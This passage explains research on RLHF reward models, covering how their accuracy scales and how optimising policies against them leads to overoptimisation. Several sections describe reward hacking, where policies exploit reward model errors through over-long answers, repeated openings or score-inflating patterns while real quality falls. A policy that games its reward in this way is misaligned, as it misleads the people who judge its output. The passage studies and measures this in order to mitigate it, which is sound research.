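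Newer evidence is even less favourable to benchmarks. *R-Align* (2026) compares two reward models that had similar scores on three benchmarks. Each was used to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy under the same conditions, and the reward rose steadily in both runs. One policy kept improving, while the other collapsed on a combined test of general ability, science, coding and instruction following.

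In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) studied creative writing, where no program can check the answer. They used a 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit votes for short stories as the gold reward model. They trained smaller judges on its labels, then trained policies on the judges' choices. Judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate at every size, but in seven of eight matched settings, policies trained with judges that answered immediately reached a higher peak.

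The same thing happened between two checkpoints of a single reward model. The model matched the gold model's labels 79.2% of the time after 250 training steps and 82.3% after 300, but the earlier checkpoint trained the better policy.

This evidence shows how highly a particular 32-billion-parameter model rates the stories, which may not match how good the writing is. The gold model answers without reasoning, so it may share quirks with the judges that do the same. When Raychev and colleagues had a different AI judge compare 80 pairs of stories, it favoured the policies trained by the quick judges 42 times, which is close to chance. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the best-rated version of such a policy had the same opening line, which few human readers would consider a success.

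A judge's size was a more reliable guide than its accuracy to the quality of the policy it trained. With judges that answered without reasoning first, a 4-billion-parameter policy trained by a 14-billion-parameter judge was rated 163 points above one trained by a 4-billion-parameter judge. On the usual Elo scale, as used in chess, that gap means winning about 72% of direct comparisons. The gains continued even when the judge was larger than the policy it trained. Among judges that reasoned first, the pattern was less regular, and the 8-billion-parameter judge slightly outperformed the 14-billion-parameter one.

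### What "scales" means when tests disagree

Wang and colleagues also found that the benefit of more comparisons can depend on the test. They had successive versions of the 72-billion-parameter WorldPM choose the best of 256 responses to each prompt in AlpacaEval and Arena Hard, two public benchmarks in which a language model judges the results. The chosen responses kept improving on Arena Hard until the reward model had trained on about 10 million comparisons, but on AlpacaEval they were best after about 600,000.

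The reward model was the same in both cases, and with more training it chose shorter responses. In Arena Hard, the judge is told to value helpful, relevant and concise answers. In AlpacaEval, the judge is told only to choose the best output from a human perspective, and the uncorrected scores correlate strongly with response length. The wording of the judge's instructions probably explains much of the difference between 600,000 useful comparisons and 10 million.

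Researchers can usually compare pretrained language models by their loss at predicting the next word, because the text itself contains that word. Reward models have no equivalent shared measure. WorldPM did scale in that its accuracy at predicting held-out StackExchange votes rose with both data and model size. Whether the extra data and parameters are worthwhile depends on how much StackExchange voters have in common with the people the policy will serve. Almost everyone shares these voters' dislike of factual errors, so results on the adversarial tests improved, but not everyone shares their views on how long an answer should be.

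Forecasting how much a reward model will improve with scale therefore requires specifying the test as well as the training dataset. An answer key is enough for mathematics, but the nearest equivalent for taste is a large set of comparisons made by the policy's own users, with enough people judging each pair to distinguish disagreement from error. A laboratory has to pay people to make these comparisons before it knows whether more training data would help.

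## How far a reward model can be optimised before it misleads

A reward model can predict people's choices accurately on ordinary responses and still train a bad policy. Optimisation selects responses with unusually high scores. Some of these responses are good and others are overrated, and stronger optimisation finds more of both. How far a laboratory can optimise before the errors outweigh the improvements depends on the reward model's size and the number of comparisons it was trained on.

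### Why quality rises and then falls

Suppose that each score is the response's true quality plus a random error, and that quality and error vary equally. If we draw 100 responses and keep the one with the highest score, about half of its lead over the average is real and half is luck. Drawing 10,000 responses increases both halves. As Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show for bell-curve errors, the real share of each extra point of score is

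$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}$$

Errors of this kind make the score promise too much, but further optimisation never makes the responses worse.

A constant error in a reward model's scores does no harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a model whose scores are all too high by the same amount still ranks every response correctly.

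Quality falls only if the reward model's errors grow in the direction that optimisation pushes the policy. Gao and colleagues give answer length as an example. If longer answers are better throughout the training comparisons, the reward model learns that longer is always better. A policy trained on its scores first moves from short answers to fuller ones, and quality rises. It then produces answers longer than any the annotators judged. The score keeps rising, but at some point the extra words make the answers worse.

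Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of summarisation policies against one reward model, weakening the KL penalty each time to allow more optimisation, and had annotators compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but heavier optimisation made them worse, until the reward model's predictions were negatively correlated with people's choices. When the researchers also optimised ROUGE, an older metric that counts words shared with a reference summary, quality peaked sooner and at a lower level, so the problem is not limited to learned rewards.

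Over-optimisation persists in current work. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes policies trained for clinical counselling and for creative writing. In both cases, the reward model's scores rose steadily while results on a separate benchmark began to fall. Penalties that evolved during training delayed the decline and produced a higher peak benchmark result.

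The curve need not rise and then fall. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls this pattern inevitable for a broad class of methods that includes best-of-N. But according to *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, the same analysis also allows steady improvement or an immediate decline under other conditions.

### Gao and colleagues' formulas

Measuring the whole curve with human judges is expensive because each point needs many labels. Gao and colleagues instead used a 6-billion-parameter gold reward model from the InstructGPT project. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The researchers kept a tenth of the pairs for validation and used the rest to train smaller reward models, called proxies, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against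 each proxy and recorded the gold model's score throughout.

They measured optimisation by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one. Anthropic's researchers had already noticed, in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that the reward model's score rises roughly in a straight line with this quantity. For best-of-N, the divergence follows directly from the number of samples:

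$$\mathrm{KL} = \ln N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

Best-of-16 gives a divergence of 1.8, and best-of-1,000 gives 5.9. The gold score, measured from the initial policy's average, then followed two different formulas:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how fast quality rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it. Each method has its own values, and this $\beta$ is unrelated to the penalty coefficient in the RLHF objective. The reinforcement learning formula cannot hold very close to $d=0$, where it would make the curve infinitely steep.

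Setting the derivative to zero shows that quality under best-of-N peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, where the gain is $\alpha^2/4\beta$. The gain falls to zero at twice that distance. Under reinforcement learning, quality peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, and the gain falls to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. For example, with invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, best-of-N works best with about 148 responses, which raises the gold score by one standard deviation. Halving $\beta$ would double the maximum gain, but reaching it would take about 24 million responses.

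Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results only up to N = 1,000. When they then ran an experiment up to N = 60,000, the formula predicted the new results accurately.

#### Larger reward models and more comparisons

With 90,000 training comparisons, the coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. Under reinforcement learning, one value of $\alpha$ fitted every proxy size and only $\beta$ changed. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so quality peaked later and higher. Gao and colleagues link $\alpha$ to the random errors described earlier and attribute $\beta$ mostly to failures on responses unlike those in the training data. If they are right, a larger reward model helps mainly because it scores unfamiliar responses more accurately.

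More comparisons also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimisation, but the researchers found no comparable rule for how the coefficients change with the amount of data. They write that these trends were "not as cleanly described as for RM size scaling". A laboratory can therefore use the formulas to forecast the benefit of a larger reward model much better than the benefit of more labels.

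In the data experiments, proxies of every size predicted the labels little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Larger proxies didn't need substantially fewer comparisons to pass this threshold, although this contradicted other results inside OpenAI. Training four times on the same comparisons didn't change the gold score, but training once on four times as many comparisons improved it substantially. The 2,000 threshold may not apply to other reward models, since Anthropic's large ones gained from as few as 500 comparisons after pretraining on forum votes.

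#### What the KL penalty does

Reinforcement learning produced a much larger KL divergence than best-of-N for the same improvement, so a KL divergence that is safe for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for the other. The two methods looked more alike when compared at equal proxy scores, and reinforcement learning reached the higher peak.

Gao and colleagues ran most of their reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. When they added one, the gold score at any given divergence stayed the same. The penalty only made the policy settle sooner, which had the same effect as stopping training early. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. If the result holds generally, the penalty limits the damage from a bad reward model but doesn't raise the best gold score a laboratory can reach with it.

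New comparisons can do that because they cover responses the policy has just learned to give. Gao and colleagues calculated the benefit of splitting a distance $d$ into $k$ rounds, each with a reward model trained on fresh labels. If the coefficients stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold score rises by $\beta d \ln k$, so each additional round helps less than the one before.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four such rounds with a gold model supplying the labels. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed, but the gains levelled off after about three rounds and some overoptimisation remained. Training on the comparisons from all rounds worked best. Restarting each round from the original policy was also safer than continuing with the latest one, because a heavily overoptimised policy rarely recovered.

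### Methods without a separate reward model

If overoptimisation came only from exploiting a separate reward model, removing that model would cure it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does remove it. The method starts from the exact solution to the RLHF objective, in which a response's probability is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, and solves for the score:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + c(x)$$

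The term $c(x)$ is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when we compare two of them. Putting this score into the reward model's loss gives

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta \ln\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)} - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)$$

where $y_c$ is the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one. The policy can now learn straight from the comparisons, without a reward model or reinforcement learning.

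Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained policies with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summarisation comparisons. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, each with seven values of $\beta$. GPT-4 judged the policies' summaries against the ones in the dataset. As $\beta$ got smaller and the policies moved further from the reference policy, the win rate still rose and then fell.

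Summary quality also fell within a single pass through the data. When $\beta$ left the policy free to move a long way, the summaries were often best after a quarter of the comparisons and got worse over the rest. Under these methods, each new comparison also optimises the policy further, so adding data without adjusting $\beta$ can do harm.

Larger policies were less prone to overoptimisation. The 1-billion-parameter policy overoptimised almost at once, whereas the 6.9-billion-parameter policy trained with IPO hardly did. Correcting for length didn't solve the problem, so the policies were exploiting more than a bias towards long summaries.

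Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted these results well, with win rates in place of gold scores. Its error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in $d$, the square root of the divergence, did about as well, and that is the shape of the best-of-N formula. The results therefore support a hump-shaped curve in $d$ but don't show which formula is right.

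Rafailov and colleagues explain the decline with a small example. A prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, all equally likely under the reference policy. One annotator prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody judges C. The DPO loss then depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of A and B, and it is lowest when they are equal. A policy that gives A and B 50% each minimises the loss, but so does one that gives them 0.5% each and C the remaining 99%. Each comparison constrains only one ratio, and there are far more possible responses than any dataset can cover, so a policy can minimise the loss while giving most of its probability to responses that nobody has judged.

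DPO usually learns from a fixed set of pairs. In the creative-writing experiments described earlier, Raychev and colleagues used an online version, in which the policy keeps generating new pairs and a judge model picks the better story. Quality still peaked and then fell. One policy, trained by a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned before answering, reached a rating of 803 from the gold model and then dropped to 501. A policy trained for just as long by the same judge without fine-tuning finished at 542, so overoptimisation had wiped out the benefit of training the judge.

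Stopping too soon can also leave a policy worse than it could have been. When Raychev and colleagues reduced the DPO penalty from 0.1 to 0.002 with a judge that answered immediately, the policy's peak rating rose from 357 to 1,122, so the larger penalties had been limiting its improvement.

### A limit that depends on labels and optimisation

Gao and colleagues' formulas describe how quality changes as optimisation increases, but not how its peak depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues approached that problem by asking how much any method could gain from a given set of labels.

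Their model starts with a large pool of possible responses, each with a true quality drawn independently from a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability $p$. Before the prompt arrives, annotators compare $M$ pairs of responses, which the researchers choose without knowing the prompt or the true qualities. The policy then sees the prompt and all the labels and picks a relevant response.

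$K$ is the KL budget, meaning the largest average divergence from the reference policy that the new policy may have. The reference policy picks without any information about quality, so its average quality is $\mu$. If $\Delta$ is how far the new policy's average exceeds that, then

$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

The limit is the smaller of two terms, one of which depends only on how far the policy moves and the other only on the labels.

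#### The limit from moving the policy

Best-of-N sampling gives the intuition for the first half. Keeping the best of $N$ responses produces a divergence of about $\ln N$, and the best of $N$ draws from a bell curve is, on average, at most $\sqrt{2\ln N}$ standard deviations above the mean. A divergence of $K$ therefore gives a gain of at most about $\sqrt{2K}$ standard deviations.

The proof covers every other method too. A standard inequality limits how much the average of any quantity $f$ can change between two distributions $P$ and $Q$:

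$$\mathbb{E}_P[f] \le D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) + \ln \mathbb{E}_Q\big[e^{f}\big]$$

Let $P$ describe the new policy's choices and $Q$ the reference policy's, and let $f$ be $t$ times the chosen response's quality above $\mu$, for any positive number $t$. The left side is then $t\Delta$. The divergence is at most $K$. Because the reference policy chooses without regard to quality, its picks follow the original bell curve, for which the last term is at most $t^2\sigma^2/2$. Dividing by $t$ gives

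$$\Delta \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

This holds for every $t$, so we can choose $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, which minimises the right side. The two terms are then equal and add up to $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. Moving the policy four times as far in KL divergence therefore only doubles the upper bound on the gain, even with perfect knowledge of which responses are best.

#### The limit from the labels

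The previous section gave this limit for the simplest case, where every response suits every prompt and the policy can at most find the best of the $2M$ compared responses. If only a fraction $p$ of responses suit a new prompt, at most $2pM$ of the compared responses do so on average. When none of these is better than average, the policy can do no better than an average response.

Let $Z$ be the amount by which the best of these responses exceeds $\mu$, or zero if none does. The gain is at most the average of $Z$. For any positive $t$, the quantity $e^{tZ}$ is no larger than 1 plus the sum of the corresponding exponentials for all the relevant compared responses. Each of those exponentials averages $e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}$, which is at least 1, and there are on average at most $2pM$ of them. The average of $e^{tZ}$ is therefore at most $1+2pM$ times that amount. In logarithms,

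$$\ln \mathbb{E}\big[e^{tZ}\big] \le \ln(1+2pM) + \frac{t^2\sigma^2}{2}$$

The exponential of an average never exceeds the average of the exponentials, so the left side is at least $t$ times the average of $Z$. Dividing by $t$ leads to

$$\Delta \le \frac{\ln(1+2pM)}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

This is the earlier expression with $\ln(1+2pM)$ in place of $K$, and its minimum is $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(1+2pM)}$. Returns diminish quickly because each additional response has to beat the best of those already compared, and exceptionally good responses are rare.

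If 1% of the pool is relevant to any given prompt ($p = 0.01$), 3,000 comparisons include about 60 relevant responses, and the labels limit the gain to 2.9 standard deviations. With 300,000 comparisons, a hundred times as many, there are about 6,000 relevant responses and the limit rises by 45%, to 4.2 standard deviations.

#### How close a method can come

An upper limit would be of little use if no method could approach it. Aouad and colleagues therefore describe a method that comes close. It takes about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses and spends the $M$ comparisons on comparing every pair of them, which gives a complete ranking. The policy then picks the highest-ranked relevant response it can afford within its KL budget. For large budgets, the gain approaches

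$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(p\sqrt{2M})\}}$$

The logarithm of $\sqrt{M}$ is half the logarithm of $M$, so for large datasets this is within a factor of about 1.4 of the limit. Random labelling errors don't change the form of the result, because each response's win rate becomes more reliable as it faces more opponents.

Aouad and colleagues conclude that the KL budget should grow in step with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A smaller budget wastes labels, and a larger one risks overoptimisation. In their formula, however, quality only levels off when the budget is too large, whereas measured quality falls. The method in their proof scores each response by its expected quality given the labels, and optimising such a score does no harm on average. The theory leaves out the systematic errors that real reward models make on unfamiliar responses.

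### How well the formula fits

The best-of-N experiment in the previous section tested the part of the formula that concerns labels. It used 600 to 300,000 comparisons from a 70-billion-parameter gold model, and proxies with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters. Aouad and colleagues repeated the test with a stand-in for reinforcement learning, which reweighted the same responses by the exponential of their scores.

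The results for the smallest proxy don't distinguish $\sqrt{\log M}$ from $\log M$. For the two larger proxies, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fit slightly better when the labels were free of noise. With the 4-billion-parameter proxy and reweighting, for example, it explained 97.0% of the variation, compared with 96.3% for $\log M$.

The choice between $\log M$ and $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, makes only a modest difference to the predicted gain in quality. If $\log M$ is right, going from 300,000 comparisons to 150 million would add as much quality as going from 600 to 300,000 did. If $\sqrt{\log M}$ is right, it would add 77% as much. Both grow much more slowly than $\sqrt{M}$, which explained only 80% of the variation for the smallest proxy.

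However, none of the candidate curves levels off. Even with a perfect reward model, choosing among 8,192 responses yields a limited gain, so part of the slowdown may come from the number of responses rather than from the labels. A test with many more responses per prompt would help separate the two causes.

#### Simulated labels and fixed pairs

Neither this experiment nor Gao and colleagues' used human labels, and *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a project that simulates human feedback with language models, shows that consistent artificial labels can hide overoptimisation that human labels would cause. When people supplied both the training labels and the final judgements, quality rose and then fell. When GPT-4 supplied both using a single fixed prompt, quality did not fall, and best-of-1,024 looked much better than reinforcement learning, although people preferred the policy trained by reinforcement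 learning. The fall reappeared in simulation once the researchers varied the prompts and reversed some labels at random.

Aouad and colleagues tested noisy labels, but their noise came from the Bradley–Terry model, in which mistakes are independent and most common when two responses are close in quality. Their test therefore left out biases that annotators share, such as a taste for flattery. Gao and colleagues say the main thing missing from their own study is this kind of mismatch between labels and what people really want.

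Aouad and colleagues also trained no policies. They only reweighted responses that the reference policy had already produced, whereas reinforcement learning gradually makes new kinds of response common. And they fixed the pairs in advance, so the formula doesn't cover labelling new responses during training as the policy learns to produce them.

#### Independent qualities and bell curves

The assumption that qualities are independent matters most. Zhu and colleagues' bound, described earlier, assumes instead that quality is a weighted sum of a fixed number of features. With enough varied comparisons, a reward model could then learn the weights almost exactly and score responses it had never seen. The labels would stop limiting the gain, and only $K$ would matter. Real reward models generalise imperfectly, so they must lie between these extremes. The good fit suggests that the independent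 version describes the slowdown well over this range, but it doesn't show that qualities are independent.

The assumption that scores follow a bell curve seems less critical. Gold scores were lopsided for all four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined, with a longer tail of bad responses than good ones, but the formula still fitted.

The errors in a reward model's scores might have a heavy tail, which means that huge errors are rare but not vanishingly so. This is more dangerous than a bell curve. Suppose a policy moves 1% of its probability to responses that had a one-in-a-million chance under the reference policy, which raises its KL divergence from that policy to only 0.08. If errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point, an error that rare is about 5 points, so the average score rises by about 0.05 points. If errors have a heavy tail, an error that rare might be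 1,000 points, and the average score then rises by 10 points with no improvement in quality.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that when a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high score while staying close to the reference policy and being no more useful than it. When the errors are light-tailed, a KL penalty can prevent this. The reward models they measured appeared to have light tails, but they warn that future ones might not.

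### Matching labels with optimisation

For a given number of labels, the two halves of the formula are equal when $K = \ln(1+2pM)$. Moving the policy further can raise the limit until $K$ reaches this value, after which only more labels can. With $p = 0.01$, the two halves are equal at the following points.

| Comparisons | Limit on the gain, in standard deviations | KL budget at the meeting point | Best-of-N with the same KL |
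|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 2.9 | 4.1 | 165 |
| 30,000 | 3.6 | 6.4 | 1,600 |
| 300,000 | 4.2 | 8.7 | 16,000 |
| 3 million | 4.7 | 11.0 | 160,000 |

Each tenfold increase in comparisons lets a laboratory search ten times as many responses. Increasing only one of the two soon stops improving results.

On the returns test, the limit rises slowly but fairly regularly with more comparisons. At \$3 each, going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons increases the cost from \$9,000 to \$900,000 and raises the limit by 1.3 standard deviations. That can still be worthwhile. If one standard deviation equals one point on the Bradley–Terry scale, people would prefer a response at the new limit to one at the old limit 79% of the time. The next hundredfold increase would cost \$89 million more and raise the limit by about 1.0 standard deviation.

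Whether more computation helps depends on how it is used. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models performed better when trained on the same 90,000 comparisons, and that the improvement was regular enough to forecast. Extra optimisation against a fixed reward model improves responses up to a point and then makes them worse. A laboratory with spare computation and no new labels should therefore try a larger reward model before training for longer against the existing one.

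That laboratory can't use the table to decide when to stop, because nobody has measured $p$ for a real set of prompts, and reinforcement learning needs much more KL divergence than best-of-N to achieve the same gain. The dependable way to find the peak is still to save copies of the policy during training and pay people to compare them.

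## What the trained model gains from more labels and more computation

In 2022, annotators preferred answers from a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and no training on human feedback. On the prompts that OpenAI's customers sent, feedback helped more than a hundredfold increase in size. It was cheap, too. Ouyang and colleagues count 3,640 petaflop/s-days of computation for pretraining GPT-3 and only 60 for the reinforcement learning that produced the largest InstructGPT model. (One petaflop/s-day is a day's work at a million billion operations a second.)

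Part of the improvement came from the example answers that InstructGPT was trained on before any comparisons. Annotators preferred the full-size InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, and to a version trained only on example answers 73% of the time. These gaps are 1.7 and 1.0 points on the Bradley–Terry scale, so if they add up, comparisons and reinforcement learning supplied a little over half of the gain. Some of the rest came simply from learning to answer instructions. When the researchers put a few examples of following instructions into GPT-3's prompt, InstructGPT's win rate fell from 85% to 71%.

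OpenAI didn't vary the number of labels in this experiment, so the result shows that the first few hundred thousand comparisons helped a lot, but not how much another few hundred thousand would have helped.

### More computation on the same labels

Hou and colleagues trained more than 20 models to find out which kinds of extra computation improve the policy. They varied the number of responses the policy generates for each prompt, the number of prompts, the size of the reward model and the size of the policy. None of these changes requires more human labels, so the experiments are relevant to the computation test but provide little evidence about returns to labels. For mathematics and code, the reward model's training data also recorded whether an answer was correct rather than which answer a person preferred.

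Most runs started from GLM4-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters, and used PPO. The table gives average scores on five tests, which cover competition mathematics, school arithmetic, graduate-level science, programming and general knowledge.

| Reward model | Responses per prompt | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None (before RLHF) | – | 50.7 |
| 9 billion parameters | 4 | 52.3 |
| 9 billion parameters | 16 | 53.0 |
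| 32 billion parameters | 4 | 53.5 |
| 32 billion parameters | 16 | 53.6 |

Going from 4 responses to 16 added 0.7 points with the smaller reward model and 0.1 with the larger one. Most of the benefit came between 1 response and 4, and Hou and colleagues recommend stopping at 4 or 8. Replacing PPO with GRPO, a variant that omits one of PPO's networks, mattered even less, changing the average by at most 0.3 points.

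Some of the shortfall comes from the training step. When the researchers used the same reward models for best-of-N sampling, increasing N improved the answers considerably more than increasing the number of responses per prompt did in policy training. The reward model could pick out good answers that the policy didn't learn to give reliably.

Adding more prompts improved the policy only slightly. In runs with over 200,000 prompts, results on mathematics and programming rose quickly at first and then hardly changed. The reward model's score kept climbing steadily throughout, so it was not a reliable sign that the policy was still improving.

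The larger reward model helped with reasoning but not with chat. On AlignBench, a test of how well a model's answers suit its users, the policy trained with the 9-billion-parameter reward model did clearly better than the one trained with the larger model. Generating 16 responses per prompt made results on this test significantly worse. Hou and colleagues suspect that the larger reward model fitted the noise in people's preferences. This is a guess, and Wang and colleagues found some evidence against it. After a correction for style, their largest reward model predicted chatbot users' choices better than a smaller one did.

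### Why larger policies gain less

With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, RLHF raised the average score on three reasoning tests by 4.4 percentage points for a 9-billion-parameter policy, but by only 1.9 points for a 200-billion-parameter policy. Hou and colleagues call this inverse scaling. If it holds generally, human feedback will help less as models get larger.

The reward model's signal may be too crude to improve a strong policy. A reward model that detects a small model's blunders might miss a large model's subtler mistakes, and its scores would then be mostly noise. But a strong policy also has fewer mistakes left to correct, so it would gain less even from a perfect signal.

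A rough calculation suggests the limits of the second explanation. Before RLHF, the 9-billion-parameter policy averaged 32% on these tests, so a gain of 4.4 points removed about 6.5% of its errors. If RLHF removed the same share of the larger policy's errors, its 1.9-point gain would imply a starting score of about 71%. That seems high for a 2024 model on graduate-level science and contest programming. Unless the larger policy was that good, RLHF removed a smaller share of its errors than of the 9-billion-parameter policy's.

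Hou and colleagues also tried a reward model with 200 billion parameters, and larger policies still gained less than smaller ones. This suggests that a small reward model was not the only cause. But enlarging a reward model adds no labels, so a shortage of labels could still have limited the gains.

The measured gain also depends on the test. Mathematics and science scores depend heavily on what a model learned in pretraining, whereas feedback mostly changes how it answers. Reinforcement learning initially lowered InstructGPT's scores on several public language tests, even as annotators came to prefer its answers. Ouyang and colleagues largely fixed the drop in scores by mixing pretraining text into the training. A 200-billion-parameter policy might therefore become much more pleasant to use while gaining just 1.9 points on reasoning, but the comparison of policy sizes covers only reasoning.

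### Five million more prompts

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) at ByteDance found the same plateau at a larger scale. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, they started with a million training prompts and collected five million more, but the policy did not improve. Its test scores peaked after about 3,500 training steps and then declined.

The reward model scored each response to the new prompts against a reference answer, with 0.5 meaning equally good. For mathematics and other reasoning problems, the reference was a known solution. For everything else, another reward model chose the best of several responses from the model before reinforcement learning. Responses to about 90% of the new prompts scored above 0.5. If these scores were accurate, the policy already beat the references on those prompts. But people who read the high-scoring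 responses found that many were worse than the references and contained patterns that inflated the score. This problem was more common and more severe at higher scores.

The policy therefore had little to learn from most of the new prompts except how to exploit the reward model. Shen and colleagues kept only the 10% of new prompts with the lowest scores, adjusted for each subject's typical scores, and added them to the original million. The policy then kept improving between steps 2,000 and 4,000, where the baseline had levelled off. Keeping 20% or 50% gave worse results.

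They also changed the order of training, starting with code and mathematics and adding other subjects later, because some kinds of reward stayed useful for longer than others. On tasks where a program checked the answer, test scores rose throughout training. Where the reward model had a known solution to compare with, scores rose until about step 2,800. Where it had only a chosen response as a reference, they began to fall after about step 2,100. The new order let the policy learn from the longer-lasting rewards before the others began to lower its scores.

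Both changes together improved results modestly. On the harder of two test sets, the average score rose from 23.9 to 25.1 for a policy with about 25 billion parameters and from 34.0 to 35.4 for one with about 150 billion. The gain did not shrink as the policy grew, in contrast to Hou and colleagues' result. Human judges also rated the larger policy higher, at 67.6 compared with 64.4, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.01). They rated five skills separately, and only the improvement in science and mathematics was statistically significant.

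The selection method is also odd in that it uses the reward model's own scores to find prompts on which the model is still reliable. A low score might instead mean that the model underrates good answers to a prompt, and training on such prompts would teach the wrong thing. The test results suggest this was usually not the case.

In a budget, a prompt does not count as a unit of human feedback. The five million prompts that Shen and colleagues added contained no new judgements about which responses were good. They gave the trained model more practice under a fixed reward model, whose errors determined how much of that practice was useful.

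### Collecting labels while the policy learns

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) took the opposite approach and changed which responses get labeled and when. The researchers trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on up to 200,000 comparisons, each on a different prompt, and compared several ways of using the labels. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger language model, supplied the labels in place of people.

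In offline training, the original policy generates all the response pairs, and annotators label them before the reward model and the policy are trained. By the end, the policy may be giving responses very different from any that annotators saw. Periodic training repeats this process in rounds, with the latest policy generating each new set of pairs. In this experiment, a round was 400 batches of 64 comparisons, or 25,600 labels. Online training updates both models after every batch of 64, so 20,000 labels are enough for over 300 rounds.

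Shorter rounds keep the labels relevant to the policy's current behavior. Gao and colleagues' formulas predicted a benefit that grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds, but Wolf and colleagues saw the gains level off after about three rounds, so it wasn't obvious that hundreds would be worthwhile.

#### The affirmative nudge

Earlier online methods had a further problem, which was that the policy improved for a while and then collapsed. Engineers could go back to an earlier copy or train more slowly, but both remedies cost performance. Asghari and colleagues prevented the collapse with a small change to the training signal. For a response $y$ compared with $y'$, the update changes the log-probability of $y$ in proportion to

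$$P(y \text{ preferred to } y') - \tfrac{1}{2} + \varepsilon$$

where the reward model supplies the probability and $\varepsilon$ is a small positive constant, the affirmative nudge. Each pair goes through the rule in both orders. If the reward model gives the first response a 70% chance of winning, then without the nudge the two responses get weights of +0.2 and −0.2. With an $\varepsilon$ of 0.05, a value chosen here for illustration, they get +0.25 and −0.15.

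It is a little surprising that this works, because adding a constant to every reward makes no difference on average in textbook reinforcement learning. But when generating responses, the policy here chose each token from only its five most likely options, so raising the probability of everything it generates shifts probability away from unlikely tokens. That probably stops the policy from drifting into nonsense that nobody has compared.

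The method also penalises movement away from a running average of the policy's recent parameters instead of a fixed reference policy. The policy can therefore change a lot overall, as long as it changes gradually and keeps receiving labels.

#### Asking about the most uncertain pair

The last part of the method is choosing which pair to label. For each prompt, the policy generates 16 responses, which make 120 possible pairs. Ordinary online training picks one pair at random, while the most efficient version picks the pair whose outcome the reward model predicts with the least certainty.

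The reward model ends in 100 small networks instead of one. Each adds the output of a fixed random network to the output of a network trained on the labels. Training makes the 100 predictions similar where there are plenty of relevant labels, but elsewhere they still differ because the random networks differ. The spread of the predictions indicates how much uncertainty remains after training. All 100 networks share the same underlying large language model, so they add less than 5% to the number of parameters.

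If all 100 networks give the first response a 50% chance of winning, a label can't favor one network over another. If half of them put the chance at 90% and the other half at 10%, the average is still 50%, but one label carries about half a bit of information about which half is right. Asghari and colleagues therefore choose the pair with the largest variance among the 100 predictions. For a prompt asking whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative, the least useful pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most useful was "positive" and "Neutral."

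*Exploration at Scale using Epistemic Neural Networks* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper from the same group, reported that choosing queries by uncertainty reduced the number needed. That work improved the reward model but left the language model unchanged. In the 2026 experiment, both improved together. With fewer than 20,000 labels, the language model matched one trained offline on 200,000.

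The online method replaced some of the labels with computation. It generated 32 responses for every label it bought, because it also trained on prompts that no annotator saw. This trade is attractive when chips get cheaper every year but annotation does not. At \$3 each, 20,000 labels cost \$60,000 and 200,000 cost \$600,000.

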